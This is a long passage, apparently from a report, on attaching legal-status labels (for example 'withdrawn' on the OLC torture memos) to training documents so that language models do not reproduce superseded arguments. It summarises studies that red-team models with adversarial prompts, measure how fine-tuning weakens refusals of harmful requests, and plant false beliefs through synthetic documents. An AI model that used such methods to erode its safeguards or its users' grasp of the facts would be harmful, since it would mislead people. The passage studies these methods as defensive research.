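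Academic writers can defend a broader exception than any of these courts recognized. In *Why Terrorism Works* (2002), the Harvard law professor Alan Dershowitz proposed torture warrants. He argued that officials who believed a captured terrorist knew the location of a bomb would torture him even if the law forbade it, so the real choice was between torture in secret and torture that a judge had authorized in advance. He expected warrants to reduce torture because officials would have to justify each request and leave a record.

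Dershowitz also thought American law left some room for torture. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to incriminate themselves in a criminal case, so he argued that officials could avoid violating it by never using the suspect's answers against him. *Leon* is similar because prosecutors did not use the parking-lot statement. But the constitutional guarantee of due process also limits what officials may do to a prisoner, even if they never use his answers in court.

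In *Not Enough Official Torture in the World?* (2005), Mirko Bagaric and Julie Clarke argue that torture is morally justifiable where it is the only way to save innocent lives. They propose weighing the number of lives at risk, how soon the harm would come, whether other means are available, how responsible the suspect is, and how likely he is to have the information. An interrogator can only guess at several of these, so a decision could look rigorous while depending on poor estimates.

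In *Are Torture Warrants Warranted?* (2004), Oren Gross proposed keeping the ban on torture absolute but letting an official break it openly in an extreme case, then ask the public to decide whether to forgive or punish her. Gross opposed warrants, but his article counts as a permissive torture text because it treats some torture as excusable. A program that sorted articles by whether they supported the legal ban would group it with the texts that oppose torture.

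The published replies mostly attack the bomb example. Elaine Scarry objected that it gives the interrogator knowledge that real officials do not have. She also argued that someone certain that torture would save a city would go ahead despite the threat of prosecution, so the ban does little harm in the one case that is supposed to justify an exception. This is a strong answer to Dershowitz unless fear of prison would make officials hesitate.

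David Luban, in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* (2005), argued that the ticking-bomb example hides what torture requires in practice. A state that wants torture available in an emergency needs trained torturers, doctors, equipment and lawyers beforehand, and these people will look for work. He doubted that judges would restrain them, since judges tend to share the assumptions of the culture around them. That doubt directly challenges Dershowitz's warrant proposal, which depends on judges refusing most requests. Dershowitz could reply that secret torture relies on the same institutions without any judge, which leaves the two disagreeing about whether legal approval would make those institutions grow.

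Jeremy Waldron's objection in *Torture and Positive Law* (2005) does not depend on such predictions. He described the ban on torture as an archetype, a rule that expresses the spirit of a whole area of law, in this case the principle that law does not rule people through brutality. In his view, other rules, such as those on police violence and cruel punishment, draw support from the ban, so a legislature that made an exception to it would weaken them too.

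A citator could not assign a red flag on the basis of these replies, and journals usually retract articles for serious errors or misconduct, not because critics have won the argument. Even an author has limited power over an article already in print. The philosopher Henry Shue conceded in *Torture* (1978) that he could not rule out torture in a sufficiently extreme imagined case, though he opposed legalizing it. In *Torture in Dreamland* (2006), he argued that the imagined case was too idealized to guide real decisions. A reader who finds only the first essay will see the concession but not the later argument against relying on it, and Shue had no official way to link the two.

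### Why the flag is missing

The table groups these texts by the reason a citator might show no negative treatment. The last column lists the person or body that could change the position.

| Text | Reason for the missing flag | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978) | Changed standard: the court raised the level of protection in *Selmouni* without overruling the judgment | The Strasbourg court, by expressly rejecting the classification in a new case |
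| Israeli ruling of 1999, with *Abu Ghosh* and *Tbeish* | Narrow exception still in force, which later judges widened | Israel's Supreme Court or parliament |
| *Leon v. Wainwright* (1984), remark about the officers | No later case: the listed citations concern confessions | The full Eleventh Circuit or the US Supreme Court, though other courts may ignore the remark |
| Dershowitz; Bagaric and Clarke; Gross | No authority to cancel: the texts never had legal force | Nobody, although an author can publish a change of mind |

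The categories overlap a little. The 1978 judgment is still final between Ireland and the United Kingdom, and the Israeli exception changed after 1999 much as the European standard did, but in the opposite direction. The categories are still useful because a developer would need a different method to find each kind of text.

A program can identify most of the scholarship by document type. A changed standard is harder to find because the program has to search later judgments for statements of principle, including ones that do not name the older case. A ruling whose exception is still in force may have an entirely favourable later history, so a person has to read the ruling to see what it allows.

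Rulings like *Leon* are the hardest to find. A search of later cases returns only approving or neutral citations, as it would for a sound decision that nobody has had reason to question. The relevant passage is a few sentences in an opinion about something else, so a developer would have to search the text for the argument rather than rely on the case's citation history.

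## How a treatment label could be attached to a training document

Most of the OLC torture memos have a clear status, so a developer could write labels for them, but training corpora usually have no place to put a label. One example is Pile of Law, a public collection of legal and government documents for training language models, which includes a subset of OLC memoranda.

### What Pile of Law records

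*Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) describes about 256 GB of text from 35 sources, including court opinions, statutes, contracts and congressional hearings. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Pile of Law*, each document has four fields (text, creation date, download date and source address), none of which gives its legal status.

For court opinions from CourtListener, the creation date is the date the site posted the opinion, not the date of the decision. A program that used this field to sort two opinions by age could put them in the wrong order, and might then treat *Plessy* as the newer authority on segregation.

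Henderson and colleagues caution that OLC memos "should not be considered ground truth for the law", though they consider the memos good examples of legal analysis. This caution is in an appendix to their paper, so training on the files alone leaves it out. They also compare the filters used to build five well-known pretraining corpora. These filters remove duplicates, toxic content and poor writing, but none checks whether a legal text is still in force.

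It is unclear whether the OLC subset contains the torture memos. Henderson and colleagues do not name the page from which they downloaded its 1,384 documents. OLC's online database has about 1,400 opinions, according to the Knight Institute's catalogue, *The OLC's Opinions*. The similar totals suggest that the subset is a copy of that database. If so, it may not include the memos, which OLC keeps in a separate reading room. A 2012 capture of OLC's page shows that OLC already kept them separate before the corpus was created.

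If the subset is a copy of the database, it contains the December 2004 opinion and the 2009 withdrawal notices but not the memos they cancelled. Two similar totals are weak evidence that it is a copy, though. Anyone with the files could find out by searching for the memos' titles or looking at the source addresses.

The memos could also be elsewhere in Pile of Law, which includes court filings with exhibits and about a billion words of congressional hearings from 1965 to 2022. Its curators set aside a quarter of each subset for validation, which tests a model on text it has not trained on. If they assigned documents at random, each withdrawal notice had a one-in-four chance of being in that quarter, even if the memo it cancelled was in the training portion.

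### A record for each document

A developer could start with a structured record for each document and use it to generate whatever mark the training method requires. The table shows such a record for the Standards memorandum of August 2002. Most of the entries come from the December 2004 opinion, in which the Justice Department identified the pages it disagreed with.

| Field | Entry for the Standards memorandum |
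|---|---|
| Issuer | Office of Legal Counsel, US Department of Justice |
| Jurisdiction | United States, federal executive branch. Interprets the federal torture statute |
| Status | Withdrawn, then superseded in its entirety |
| Acting authority | OLC. The deputy attorney general announced the withdrawal, and OLC's opinion of 30 December 2004 replaced the memorandum |
| Date | Withdrawn June 2004; superseded 30 December 2004 |
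| Passages affected | All. Page 1 (organ failure) and page 19 ("excruciating and agonizing" pain) expressly rejected. Pages 31–46 (presidential power and defences) dropped without a decision |
| Reasons | Pages 1 and 19: definition of severe pain too narrow. Pages 31–46: discussion unnecessary |
| Confidence | High for the withdrawal and replacement. Moderate for the list of passages, because the later opinion disagrees with the memorandum on other points too. Moderate that OLC has not reinstated it |

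The record distinguishes the passages OLC rejected from those it only left out. A label that gave "wrong definition of pain" as the reason for withdrawing the whole memorandum would be false for sixteen of its pages.

Each field needs its own confidence rating because the evidence for them differs so much. The deputy attorney general announced the withdrawal, but outsiders can't rule out a later private opinion reviving the withdrawn one. When the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) asked for a list of opinions from January 2014 to March 2017, OLC listed 24 unclassified ones but blacked out the titles and dates of 11. A reviving opinion could be on such a list without anyone outside the government knowing. The record should therefore also give the date when someone last checked the status.

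The status field needs a value for documents that nobody has checked, and another for texts that never had legal force, such as law review articles.

Each record also needs its own identifier, because titles and dates are unreliable. The abstract of the December 2004 opinion on the Justice Department's website gives the title of the memorandum that the opinion replaced as "Standards of Conduct under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340–2340A", leaving out the words "for Interrogation". A program that required an exact title would find no match, and if it then searched by date, it would find three documents from 1 August 2002.

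### Five ways to use the record

The simplest use is to remove documents with a negative status from the corpus. This takes almost no work once the records exist, and it is safer than filtering by vocabulary. Henderson and colleagues found that four automatic filters gave toxicity scores between 0.52 and 0.94 to a passage in *Loving v. Virginia* (1967) that quotes a ban on interracial marriage that the Supreme Court struck down in that case. The same filters gave scores between 0.26 and 0.54 to a passage from *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), which denied citizenship to Black Americans. A filter that deleted whole documents based on these scores could remove *Loving* and keep *Dred Scott*.

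A filter for the word "torture" could go wrong in the same way. The December 2004 opinion begins "Torture is abhorrent", while the Zubaydah opinion is titled "Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative". Removing documents by status avoids this, but the model then learns about the withdrawn arguments only from other people's descriptions. It would be poorly prepared to explain what OLC advised in 2002, or to recognize the same reasoning in a new memorandum. Removal by status would also delete *Roe*, including the procedural holdings that are still law.

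A gentler option is to down-weight the document, so that each of its tokens changes the model's parameters less. Applying a weight is easy, but it is hard to decide what the weight should be, and unlabelled copies can cancel most of its effect. If a corpus has 21 copies of a memorandum and the developer recognizes only one, giving it a weight of 0.1 while the others keep a weight of 1, the total weight falls from 21 to 20.1, or by about 4%.

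A control token is a new symbol in the model's vocabulary that stands for a status such as "withdrawn". The developer puts this one token before each document with that status, and the model has to learn its meaning from the documents that follow it. Half a dozen torture memos would be far too few for this, so the developer would have to use the same token on thousands of other withdrawn or overruled texts. A single token also can't show which passages are affected or why.

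A written header gives the same information in ordinary words. The header for the Standards memorandum might read: "Withdrawn by the US Office of Legal Counsel in June 2004 and superseded on 30 December 2004. Not current advice on the US torture statute. Status checked January 2026." This takes about 40 tokens, and the model has already partly learned what the words mean from the rest of its training.

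Removing duplicate text from a corpus can also remove treatment headers. Deduplication of C4, a widely used web corpus, targeted repeated spans of three sentences. If thousands of judgments began with the same three-sentence notice, a similar procedure would remove nearly all of the notices. A developer should therefore add the headers after deduplication.

Vague headers may do harm too. The Department of Justice's 2009 press release about the Zubaydah opinion and the three opinions of May 2005 now has a banner calling it archived content that "may be outdated". The release accurately reports that the president had halted the interrogation techniques, but the banner makes this correction look unreliable.

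The developer could also mark passages within the document, much as KeyCite puts orange brackets around paragraphs at risk. This is the most precise method and the most expensive, because someone with legal training has to read both the old text and the new one. Page numbers may not help with a plain-text copy that has lost its page breaks, so the record should also store the opening words of each passage. Marking only pages 1 and 19 of the Standards memorandum would make the other pages look sound, even though OLC withdrew the whole memorandum. A document with marked passages therefore also needs a label for the whole text.

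Finally, the developer could place the cancelling text beside the document in the same training example. This requires no summary, and it gives the model the exact words of the office that cancelled the document. Barron's notice of April 2009 is short, so including it with each of the four opinions it withdrew would add little text. For the Standards memorandum, the developer could use the abstract of the replacement opinion, which is about 110 words long.

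Most language models predict tokens from left to right, so the notice must come before the memorandum, as a header, to affect how the model predicts the memorandum's words.

This method requires a good cancelling text. Barron gave no legal reasons, so a model trained on his notice would learn that the opinions are withdrawn but not what was wrong with them. The full December 2004 opinion gives reasons, but its footnote 8 also affirms the conclusions of OLC's other detainee opinions. *Leon v. Wainwright* and law review articles have no cancelling text to add.

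For long government memoranda, a written header generated from the record looks like the best compromise. It can list who acted, when and on which passages, and a developer can regenerate it when the record changes. This judgment is based only on the header's content and the effort of producing and updating it, and it assumes that models learn to use the header.

### The conditional-training objective

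Conditional training is the general method behind control tokens and headers. In ordinary pretraining, the developer looks for parameters that give the documents in the corpus a high probability. In conditional training, she looks for parameters that give each document a high probability when its label comes first. She maximizes

J(θ) = Σᵢ log p_θ(dᵢ | cᵢ)

where the terms have these meanings:

- θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters.
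- dᵢ is the text of document number i.
- cᵢ is that document's label, either a control token or a written header.
- p_θ(dᵢ | cᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the whole text after reading the label.
- log is the logarithm, which turns the product of many small token probabilities into a sum.
- Σᵢ adds up the results for every document in the corpus.

The probability of a document comes from its tokens, w₁, w₂ and so on. For a single document,

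log p_θ(d | c) = Σₜ log p_θ(wₜ | c, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

so the model predicts each token from the label and all the tokens before it. Take the passage in which Bybee compared severe pain to the pain of organ failure. Ordinary pretraining makes the word "failure" more probable after the preceding words. Conditional training makes it more probable after the preceding words and a "withdrawn" label.

The model therefore still learns to reproduce the passage, and no term in the formula lowers the probability of the same argument under an "in force" label. Ideally, the model would associate the argument only with the label attached to the passage, but it uses the same parameters under both labels, so some of what it learns will probably carry over.

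The position of the label changes what the model learns. If the label c comes at the end of document d, the training objective for that document is log p_θ(d) + log p_θ(c | d). The first term is ordinary pretraining on the unlabelled text, and the second trains the model to predict the label from the text. The second term might be useful for building a citator, but the model would still learn the memorandum as it does now.

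The developer also has to decide what happens when a user asks a question without supplying a label. In probability terms, an unlabelled text is a mixture of all the statuses:

p(d) = Σ_c p(c) p(d | c)

Here p(c) is how common each status is, so a model given no label may draw on withdrawn and current texts together. The developer could automatically add an "in force" label to every conversation, but this might hinder a historian who wants to know what OLC believed in 2002. She could also leave some training documents unlabelled so that the model learns to work without a label, but it would then learn some withdrawn texts with no warning attached.

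The down-weighting method has a similar formula, Σᵢ wᵢ log p_θ(dᵢ), where wᵢ is now a document's weight. A weight of zero removes the document. A lower weight makes the model learn less from the memorandum, but the formula has no label, so the model does not learn why the memorandum deserves less trust.

### Copies, quotations and chunks

A developer who labels one copy of a memorandum also has to find the other copies. The American Civil Liberties Union's Torture Database has three records for the December 2004 opinion, each under a different title. *OLC Memo* (Levin, 2004) uses the published title, "Definition of Torture". The Office of Legal Counsel's *OLC Memo* (2004) uses "Legal Standards Applicable", and the Office of Legal Counsel's *DOJ Memo* (2004) uses "Legal Standards of Conduct for Interrogation".

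The last title is very close to that of the memorandum OLC had withdrawn, so a program that matched titles loosely could label the replacement opinion "withdrawn". The database also marks that record as having a newer version. The newer version is another copy of the same opinion, but a program might treat the mark as a sign that OLC had changed its advice.

A search for the exact official text of the June 2009 notice, *Withdrawal of Office of Legal Counsel Opinion* (Barron, 2009), would miss one machine-read copy because of scanning errors. In that copy, "Washington" appears as "WaslJingcoll" and fragments of the subject line are repeated.

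MinHash, a standard technique for finding near-duplicates, estimates how many short word sequences two documents share, so it tolerates some of these errors. Many corpus builders already use it to delete extra copies. The developer should label every copy that remains.

A document that quotes a withdrawn opinion shouldn't automatically receive that opinion's label. The December 2004 opinion quotes the organ-failure definition three times in its first three pages, always to reject it. Labelling every document that contains those words would mark this correction as withdrawn. Congressional hearings and news reports raise the same problem. A hearing transcript isn't a withdrawn legal opinion, and a senator who reads out the definition to condemn it may be right.

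A reasonable rule would give nearly complete copies the full label and mark only the quoted words in other documents, with a pointer to the record. Software would have to recognize the quotations, and the rule would miss a hearing that might summarize the memorandum without quoting it.

Developers also split long documents into chunks that fit a model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Henderson and colleagues trained their model on chunks of 512 tokens. They warn that if a quotation of offensive language fills most of a chunk, the model learns it as if the writer had used the language directly. A chunk could likewise contain a quotation from a torture memo but not the text condemning it.

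When a memorandum is split into chunks, a header at the top appears only in the first. The Standards memorandum has at least 46 pages. At an assumed 500 tokens a page, that is about 23,000 tokens, or 45 chunks of 512 tokens, 44 of which would have no header. The developer could repeat the 40-token header in every chunk, which would take up about 8% of each. With chunks of 8,192 tokens, the memorandum would fit into three, and the header would take up only about 0.5% of a full one. Even with larger chunks, any document that needs more than one still needs the header in each.

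Splitting also affects software that looks for passages to mark. Henderson and colleagues took 5,000 sentences that one filter had rated toxic and added the two sentences before and after each. The toxicity scores fell by 55 to 57 percentage points. Some of the sentences were harmless in context, but others were plainly offensive, and the filter missed them in the longer text. A program that marked permissive passages about torture would need testing at the chunk length the developer planned to use.

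### When the status changes after training

A citator can change its flag within hours of a ruling, but a label in training data stays as it was when the developer trained the model. Pile of Law's court opinions run to the end of 2022, and a May 2024 capture of *pile-of-law* on Hugging Face shows no change to the loading script after 8 January 2023. In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. A developer who had labelled *Chevron* "in force" in early 2023 would have been right at the time, but every model trained on that label after the ruling would have learned something false.

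If a case is later overruled, a dated label such as "no overruling found as of January 2023" does less damage than "good law" because it remains true. The model still has to learn that a status can change after the date in the label, and a control token for "in force" does not include a date unless the developer adds one.

The developer should keep the records in a separate database, linked to the texts by identifiers, and generate new labels for each training run. To update a model already in use, the developer could fine-tune it on examples that reflect the change, or have software look up the current record when a user asks about a document. The lookup is safer for recent changes and resembles the date-based retrieval that helped models with German tenancy law. But it works only if the software detects that the question involves a document with a record, and it may miss a question that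 repeats Bybee's argument without naming the memorandum.

### Who could supply the labels

The Constitution Annotated, a treatise that the Congressional Research Service prepares for Congress, includes a free official table of Supreme Court decisions that the Court itself later overruled. This is the table that lists *Plessy* under a 1956 bus case. US copyright does not protect works of the federal government, so a developer can copy the table. But because it covers only Supreme Court decisions, it would supply no label for any of the torture memos.

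OLC's own publications are the best source for those, because they identify the opinions they cancel. Catalogues can help a developer find these documents but are poor substitutes for reading them. The Knight Institute's entry for Barron's April 2009 notice describes it as withdrawing four opinions on CIA interrogations but doesn't name them. The Knight Institute also discloses that AI tools wrote some of its descriptions. For opinions in OLC's database, the catalogue lists the date of writing as the release date, because OLC does not give release dates. This would mislead a developer who wanted to know when an opinion became public.

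The main torture memos are few enough for a lawyer to label by hand. Pile of Law's OLC subset has 1,384 documents, and at half an hour each, labelling them all would take one lawyer about 690 hours, or 17 working weeks. Labelling millions of court opinions would require an automated citator. The Free Law Project's open citator is the obvious candidate, though its errors would carry over into the labels.

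Shepard's and KeyCite have the widest coverage, but their publishers own the data and control access through subscription contracts. A publisher may sue a company that trains on its material, as Thomson Reuters did in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross, a start-up, trained a legal search engine on questions and answers that contractors had written with the help of Westlaw headnotes. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas, sitting in the federal trial court in Delaware, held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. He rejected its defence of fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent, partly because Ross was building a competitor to Westlaw.

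The ruling concerned headnotes, not treatment flags. Copyright doesn't protect facts, including the fact that *Dobbs* overruled *Roe*, which anyone can take from the opinion. A phrase such as "questioned by" reflects more of an editor's judgment, and a publisher could argue that its flags as a whole are a protected compilation. Bibas also stressed that Ross's product was not generative AI, so a court might treat a language model differently. The Third Circuit agreed in 2025 to hear an appeal, so a developer would need to check whether the ruling still stands.

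The subscription contract might forbid a developer from copying individual flags even if copyright law allowed it. A licence from the publisher would solve both problems, but it would have to permit redistribution if the developer wanted to release the labels in an open corpus.

### What existing provenance standards can express

Provenance standards are shared formats for recording where data came from and what happened to them. The table compares five that a developer might use, including two designed for legal documents.

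| Standard | What it describes | Use for a treatment label |
|---|---|---|
| Croissant, from the industry group MLCommons | A machine-learning dataset, its files and its fields | Can declare a status field for each document, but does not define the possible values |
| C2PA, also known as Content Credentials | The origin and editing history of a file, with a digital signature | Can show who signed a file and whether it has changed. A withdrawn memorandum can have a perfectly valid signature |
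| PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium | The people and activities that produced or changed an item | Can link a revision to the original and record when an item expired, but has no legal categories |
| European Legislation Identifier | Statutes and similar legal acts | Can record whether an act is in force and which later act repealed it. Does not cover case law |
| Akoma Ntoso, from the standards body OASIS | Legislation, judgments and parliamentary documents | Can mark that one judgment overrules, distinguishes or questions another |

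Akoma Ntoso is the closest to a citator. A developer could borrow its terms for court decisions and add "withdrawn" and "reliance restricted" for OLC opinions. The developer could then use Croissant to show other developers that the dataset has a status field. C2PA would be useful for confirming that a withdrawal notice came from the Justice Department.

These formats keep their information in tags, separate files or signed attachments. Programs that prepare training data usually extract the plain text and discard the rest, as Pile of Law did when it reduced EU legislation and European Court of Human Rights judgments to the same four fields as its other documents. A developer who adopted one of these formats would still have to turn each record into a token or a written header before training.

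## What models learn from labelled documents

Suppose a developer has put a "withdrawn" header on the Standards memorandum and trained a model on it. She could then test for three outcomes:

- Status knowledge: when a user asks about the memorandum, the model answers that OLC withdrew it.
- Steering: when the prompt has an "in force" label, the model does not apply the memorandum's definition of torture.
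- Default avoidance: when a user asks an ordinary question about interrogation, with no label, the model does not apply the definition either.

A model can achieve one of these without the others. Huang and colleagues' models, for example, could usually identify which version of Chinese law a provision came from, but often cited the wrong version in cases governed by the old law. Default avoidance matters most in practice because few users will type a label before their question.

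No published experiment appears to have trained a model on labels of legal status, either for overruled judgments or for texts about torture. The closest experiments use labels for a document's source, toxicity, quality or reliability.

### Steering a model with a label

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) used labels to steer a language model. They trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text and put a code for the source, such as Wikipedia or Books, at the start of every training sequence. The sequences were only 256 or 512 tokens long, so the code recurred throughout a long document, as a treatment header would have to.

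The code could change whether the model described a position or argued for it. After the Wikipedia code and the words "Anarchism is", the model described a political philosophy and its branches. After the Books code and the same words, it called anarchism the "only true and practical form of Socialism". A treatment label would need to have a similar effect, so that the model reports what OLC advised in 2002 rather than giving that advice itself. Samples like these show that a code can have this effect, but they don't show how often it does.

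Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, measured the effect on a much smaller model, with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.32 billion tokens. A classifier scored each sentence for toxicity, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" token before the sentence depending on its score. They had the trained model generate 4,096 passages, each after a "good" token. These passages had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for passages from a model trained without labels.

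The study also tested removal and down-weighting. Removing the worst documents was a strong competitor to labelling, but in two further tasks, avoiding personal information and following a style guide for computer code, it reduced the model's general ability more than any other method did. Two ways of giving better text more weight improved the scores only slightly and also reduced general ability. Labels before each sentence worked substantially better than one label per document, which supports marking individual passages.

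Steering had limits even here. The researchers used another language model to search for prompts that would produce bad output. The labelled model resisted these prompts better than the unlabelled one, but its scores were still getting worse after ten rounds.

A bigger problem is that results for toxicity probably overstate what a treatment label could do, because toxicity is visible in the text. A model can learn that the "bad" token goes with insults and threats, then avoid them. But nothing in the Standards memorandum shows that OLC withdrew it, and its prose resembles that of opinions still in force. Withdrawn texts have no common style to avoid, so the model would have to connect the label with the memorandum's particular arguments.

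*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) is a closer match because its label concerns a factual claim. It describes fine-tuning a model on news articles, textbook passages and other synthetic documents that take a given fact for granted, with about 200 to 500 documents for each fact. A block before each document stated the fact. After this training, putting a fact in the block worked better than telling the original model to accept it, but the model stopped accepting the fact when a user argued against it over several turns. Models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact, without the block, were more resistant to such arguments. An "in force" label might similarly keep the organ-failure definition out of a model's first answer but not out of later ones if the user kept arguing for it.

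### When the prompt has no label

A model that trains only on labelled text can do badly without labels. Gao, Wettig and colleagues at Princeton trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens, putting the name of the source website before each document (*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, 2025). When tested without website names, the model averaged 50.3 on ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 55.7 for a model that had never seen the names.

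The researchers solved this by leaving out the names for the last 10% of training. This raised the average score to 56.7, which ordinary training reached only with 240 billion tokens. Mixing the same proportion of unlabelled text throughout training worked almost as well (56.4). They trained only one model for each comparison, but expected little variation between runs.

Site names in the prompt still affected the model's output after this unlabelled stage. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the name of a trivia site, 54.7% with no name, and 53.6% with the name of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's name reduced the toxicity of the model's output several-fold.

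If an unlabelled final training stage included the Standards memorandum, it could undo some of what the model learned from treatment labels. A developer could leave withdrawn texts out of that stage. The model would still learn to work without labels, and every copy of the memorandum it saw would carry the header. This looks like the best arrangement on the current evidence, but nobody seems to have tested it.

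In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found a further problem with short prompts. They trained small models on artificial languages whose texts followed one of 32 combinations of grammatical rules. About half the training texts had no labels, and the rest were preceded by up to five labels identifying their rules. The researchers then gave the models the beginning of a text without labels and checked whether the models completed it grammatically. The table shows the share of correct completions.

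| Labels used in training | Prompt of 5 tokens | Prompt of 10 tokens | Prompt of 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% |

With a five-token prompt, the models trained on three or five labels could not identify which rules applied, even though half of their training data was unlabelled. With longer prompts, the models trained on labels did about as well as the others and sometimes better.

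Gao and colleagues' model may have avoided the problem because most of its test prompts were long, with five worked examples each. A question such as "Can an interrogator keep a prisoner awake for a week?" is short and gives few clues about which body of law to use. The collapse to zero is a good reason to test a labelled model on short questions, although it might not occur there because artificial grammars differ greatly from legal English.

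### Tags on harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for safety and inserted a warning tag only in the unsafe passages, at random positions amounting to 5% of a passage's length. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on this text and tested them on harmful requests that contained no label.

The software also used the tag when the model generated answers. At each step, the software compared several possible continuations and discarded the half that the model predicted were most likely to be followed by the tag. The user therefore did not have to supply a label.

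After ordinary safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which are unrelated to safety, and tested them again. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded. Rows three to six each add something to the row above.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
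| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Plus unsafe text rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6% |
| Plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus lessons on why some requests are harmful | 20.0% |
| Plus warning tags | About 8% |
| Standard pretraining, with tags only in fine-tuning | About 30% |

Removing the unsafe text made the model slightly easier to misuse. According to Maini and colleagues, the model had not learned how to respond to such material because it had never seen any. This is a reason not to simply delete the torture memos, although a legal argument is quite different from a request for help with a crime.

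The explanations and refusals lowered the success rate more than the tags did. In one rewrite, a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. A header that gives only a status and a date is more like the tags than like this conversation.

The last row suggests labels should be in the data from the start. But the comparison may not isolate timing, because the 8% model also seems to have had the rewritten text, refusals and lessons in its pretraining. Korbak and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on personal information. Their model scored 0.0013 with labels throughout training and 0.0018 with labels only in the second half (lower is better).

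A model that refused to discuss the torture memos would be of little use to a historian or a lawyer. Maini and colleagues are inconsistent about this risk. In their introduction they mention a modest loss of helpfulness from excessive refusals, but they found no such loss in their test on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics.

### Learning which texts to trust

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a model could learn from a meaningless tag how far to rely on a text. They gave famous people random aliases, then fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions of the aliases (for instance, that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra) and on questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings. The answers always agreed with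 definitions that had one tag and always contradicted definitions that had the other, so the tag indicated whether a definition was reliable.

Next, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, all of them correct, with no questions or answers to confirm or contradict them. When they later asked about these aliases, the model did better on those whose definitions had the reliable string. It had therefore learned less from text with the unreliable string, even though the questions contained no label.

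This is the best evidence that a treatment label could produce default avoidance. Unlike toxicity, a definition's reliability was not visible in its wording, so the model had to learn it from other documents. The effect was small, and the model still learned some false information from the unreliable definitions in the first stage. The effect became noticeable at about a billion parameters and grew with model size, but shrank when the model processed more examples per update. On one test, definitions marked with a completely new string influenced the model more than those marked with the string for reliable definitions, and the researchers could not explain why.

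The model ignored the tags when they were right only half the time, and so carried no information, but when they were right 95% of the time, it relied on them more than on whether the definition fitted the answers. A false "overruled" label on a judgment that enforces the torture ban could therefore weaken what a model learns from that judgment, even if many other documents support it.

A model may not be able to report a label that has affected it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues examined a model's internal activity while it answered questions about an alias, to see whether they could tell which string had come with the definition. They could when the alias came before the string, but not when the string came first, as it would in a header. A model might therefore learn a document's status better from a header that names the document first ("Standards memorandum, 1 August 2002: withdrawn")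 than from one that starts with "Withdrawn", though this is a guess from a single experiment on very short texts.

Another experiment used "is" and "is not" in place of the random strings and skipped the first stage of training. The model learned more from the "is" statements than from the "is not" statements when asked whom an alias stood for, but not when asked something like which country the person had lived in. Similarly, a model trained on written headers might answer a direct question about the memorandum better than a question about interrogation that requires the same knowledge.

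*Taken out of context* (2023) found a similar effect with named sources. Its fine-tuning data contained conflicting descriptions of chatbots from different news sources, along with examples that agreed with one source more often than with another. In every condition, the model learned to give the more reliable source's answer.

But a document's looking unreliable is not enough to make a model discount it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that stated false facts, and varied how credible the documents looked. This made little difference to how well the models learned the false facts. It mattered more that the documents stated the facts directly and agreed with one another. Presumably this was because the data contained nothing, like the contradictory answers in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, to teach the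 models that less credible documents were wrong.

The effect of a treatment label would depend on the rest of the corpus. The model would need to see many documents labelled "withdrawn" or "overruled" whose claims other documents contradict. *Plessy* is a good example, because thousands of texts reject it. The evidence against the torture memos is more mixed, because the opinion that replaced the Standards memorandum contradicts only some of its claims, and the opinions of 2005 and 2007 repeat one another's conclusions. A model could learn from overruled cases that labelled texts are unreliable and apply this to the memos, but it is unknown whether it would do so across such different kinds of document.

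### How detailed a label should be

Citator flags have only a few colours, which may be too few for a model to learn much from. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on documents with different labels placed before them. One label was a quality score rounded to three levels, and another was the same score on a scale at least ten times finer. The three-level scores brought no noticeable benefit, but with the finer scores the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match the general ability that ordinary training reached after 100 billion.

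Placing the coarse score after the document did help. The model then had to predict the score from the text, and it matched ordinary training after 80 billion tokens. When labels came first, Fan and colleagues left the label tokens out of the training objective, so the model was never trained to produce them. Gao and colleagues did the same because including those tokens slightly reduced test scores.

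Leaving the header's tokens out of the training objective makes sense for faster training, but it would probably weaken the model's knowledge of a text's status, because the model would not be trained directly to produce words like "withdrawn by the Office of Legal Counsel". A developer who wants the model to report a text's status should include the header in the training objective or add ordinary sentences about the withdrawal elsewhere in the corpus.

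Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, give an idea of how much repetition this could take. They trained models on invented biographies and measured how many facts the models stored. Models reached full capacity when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about half of it when each appeared 100 times. If each of the Standards memorandum's 45 chunks of 512 tokens had a header, a model would see the memorandum's status in those headers only 45 times per pass. It would also see the withdrawal mentioned in news reports and histories, but for an obscure opinion, the headers might be almost the only source of that information.

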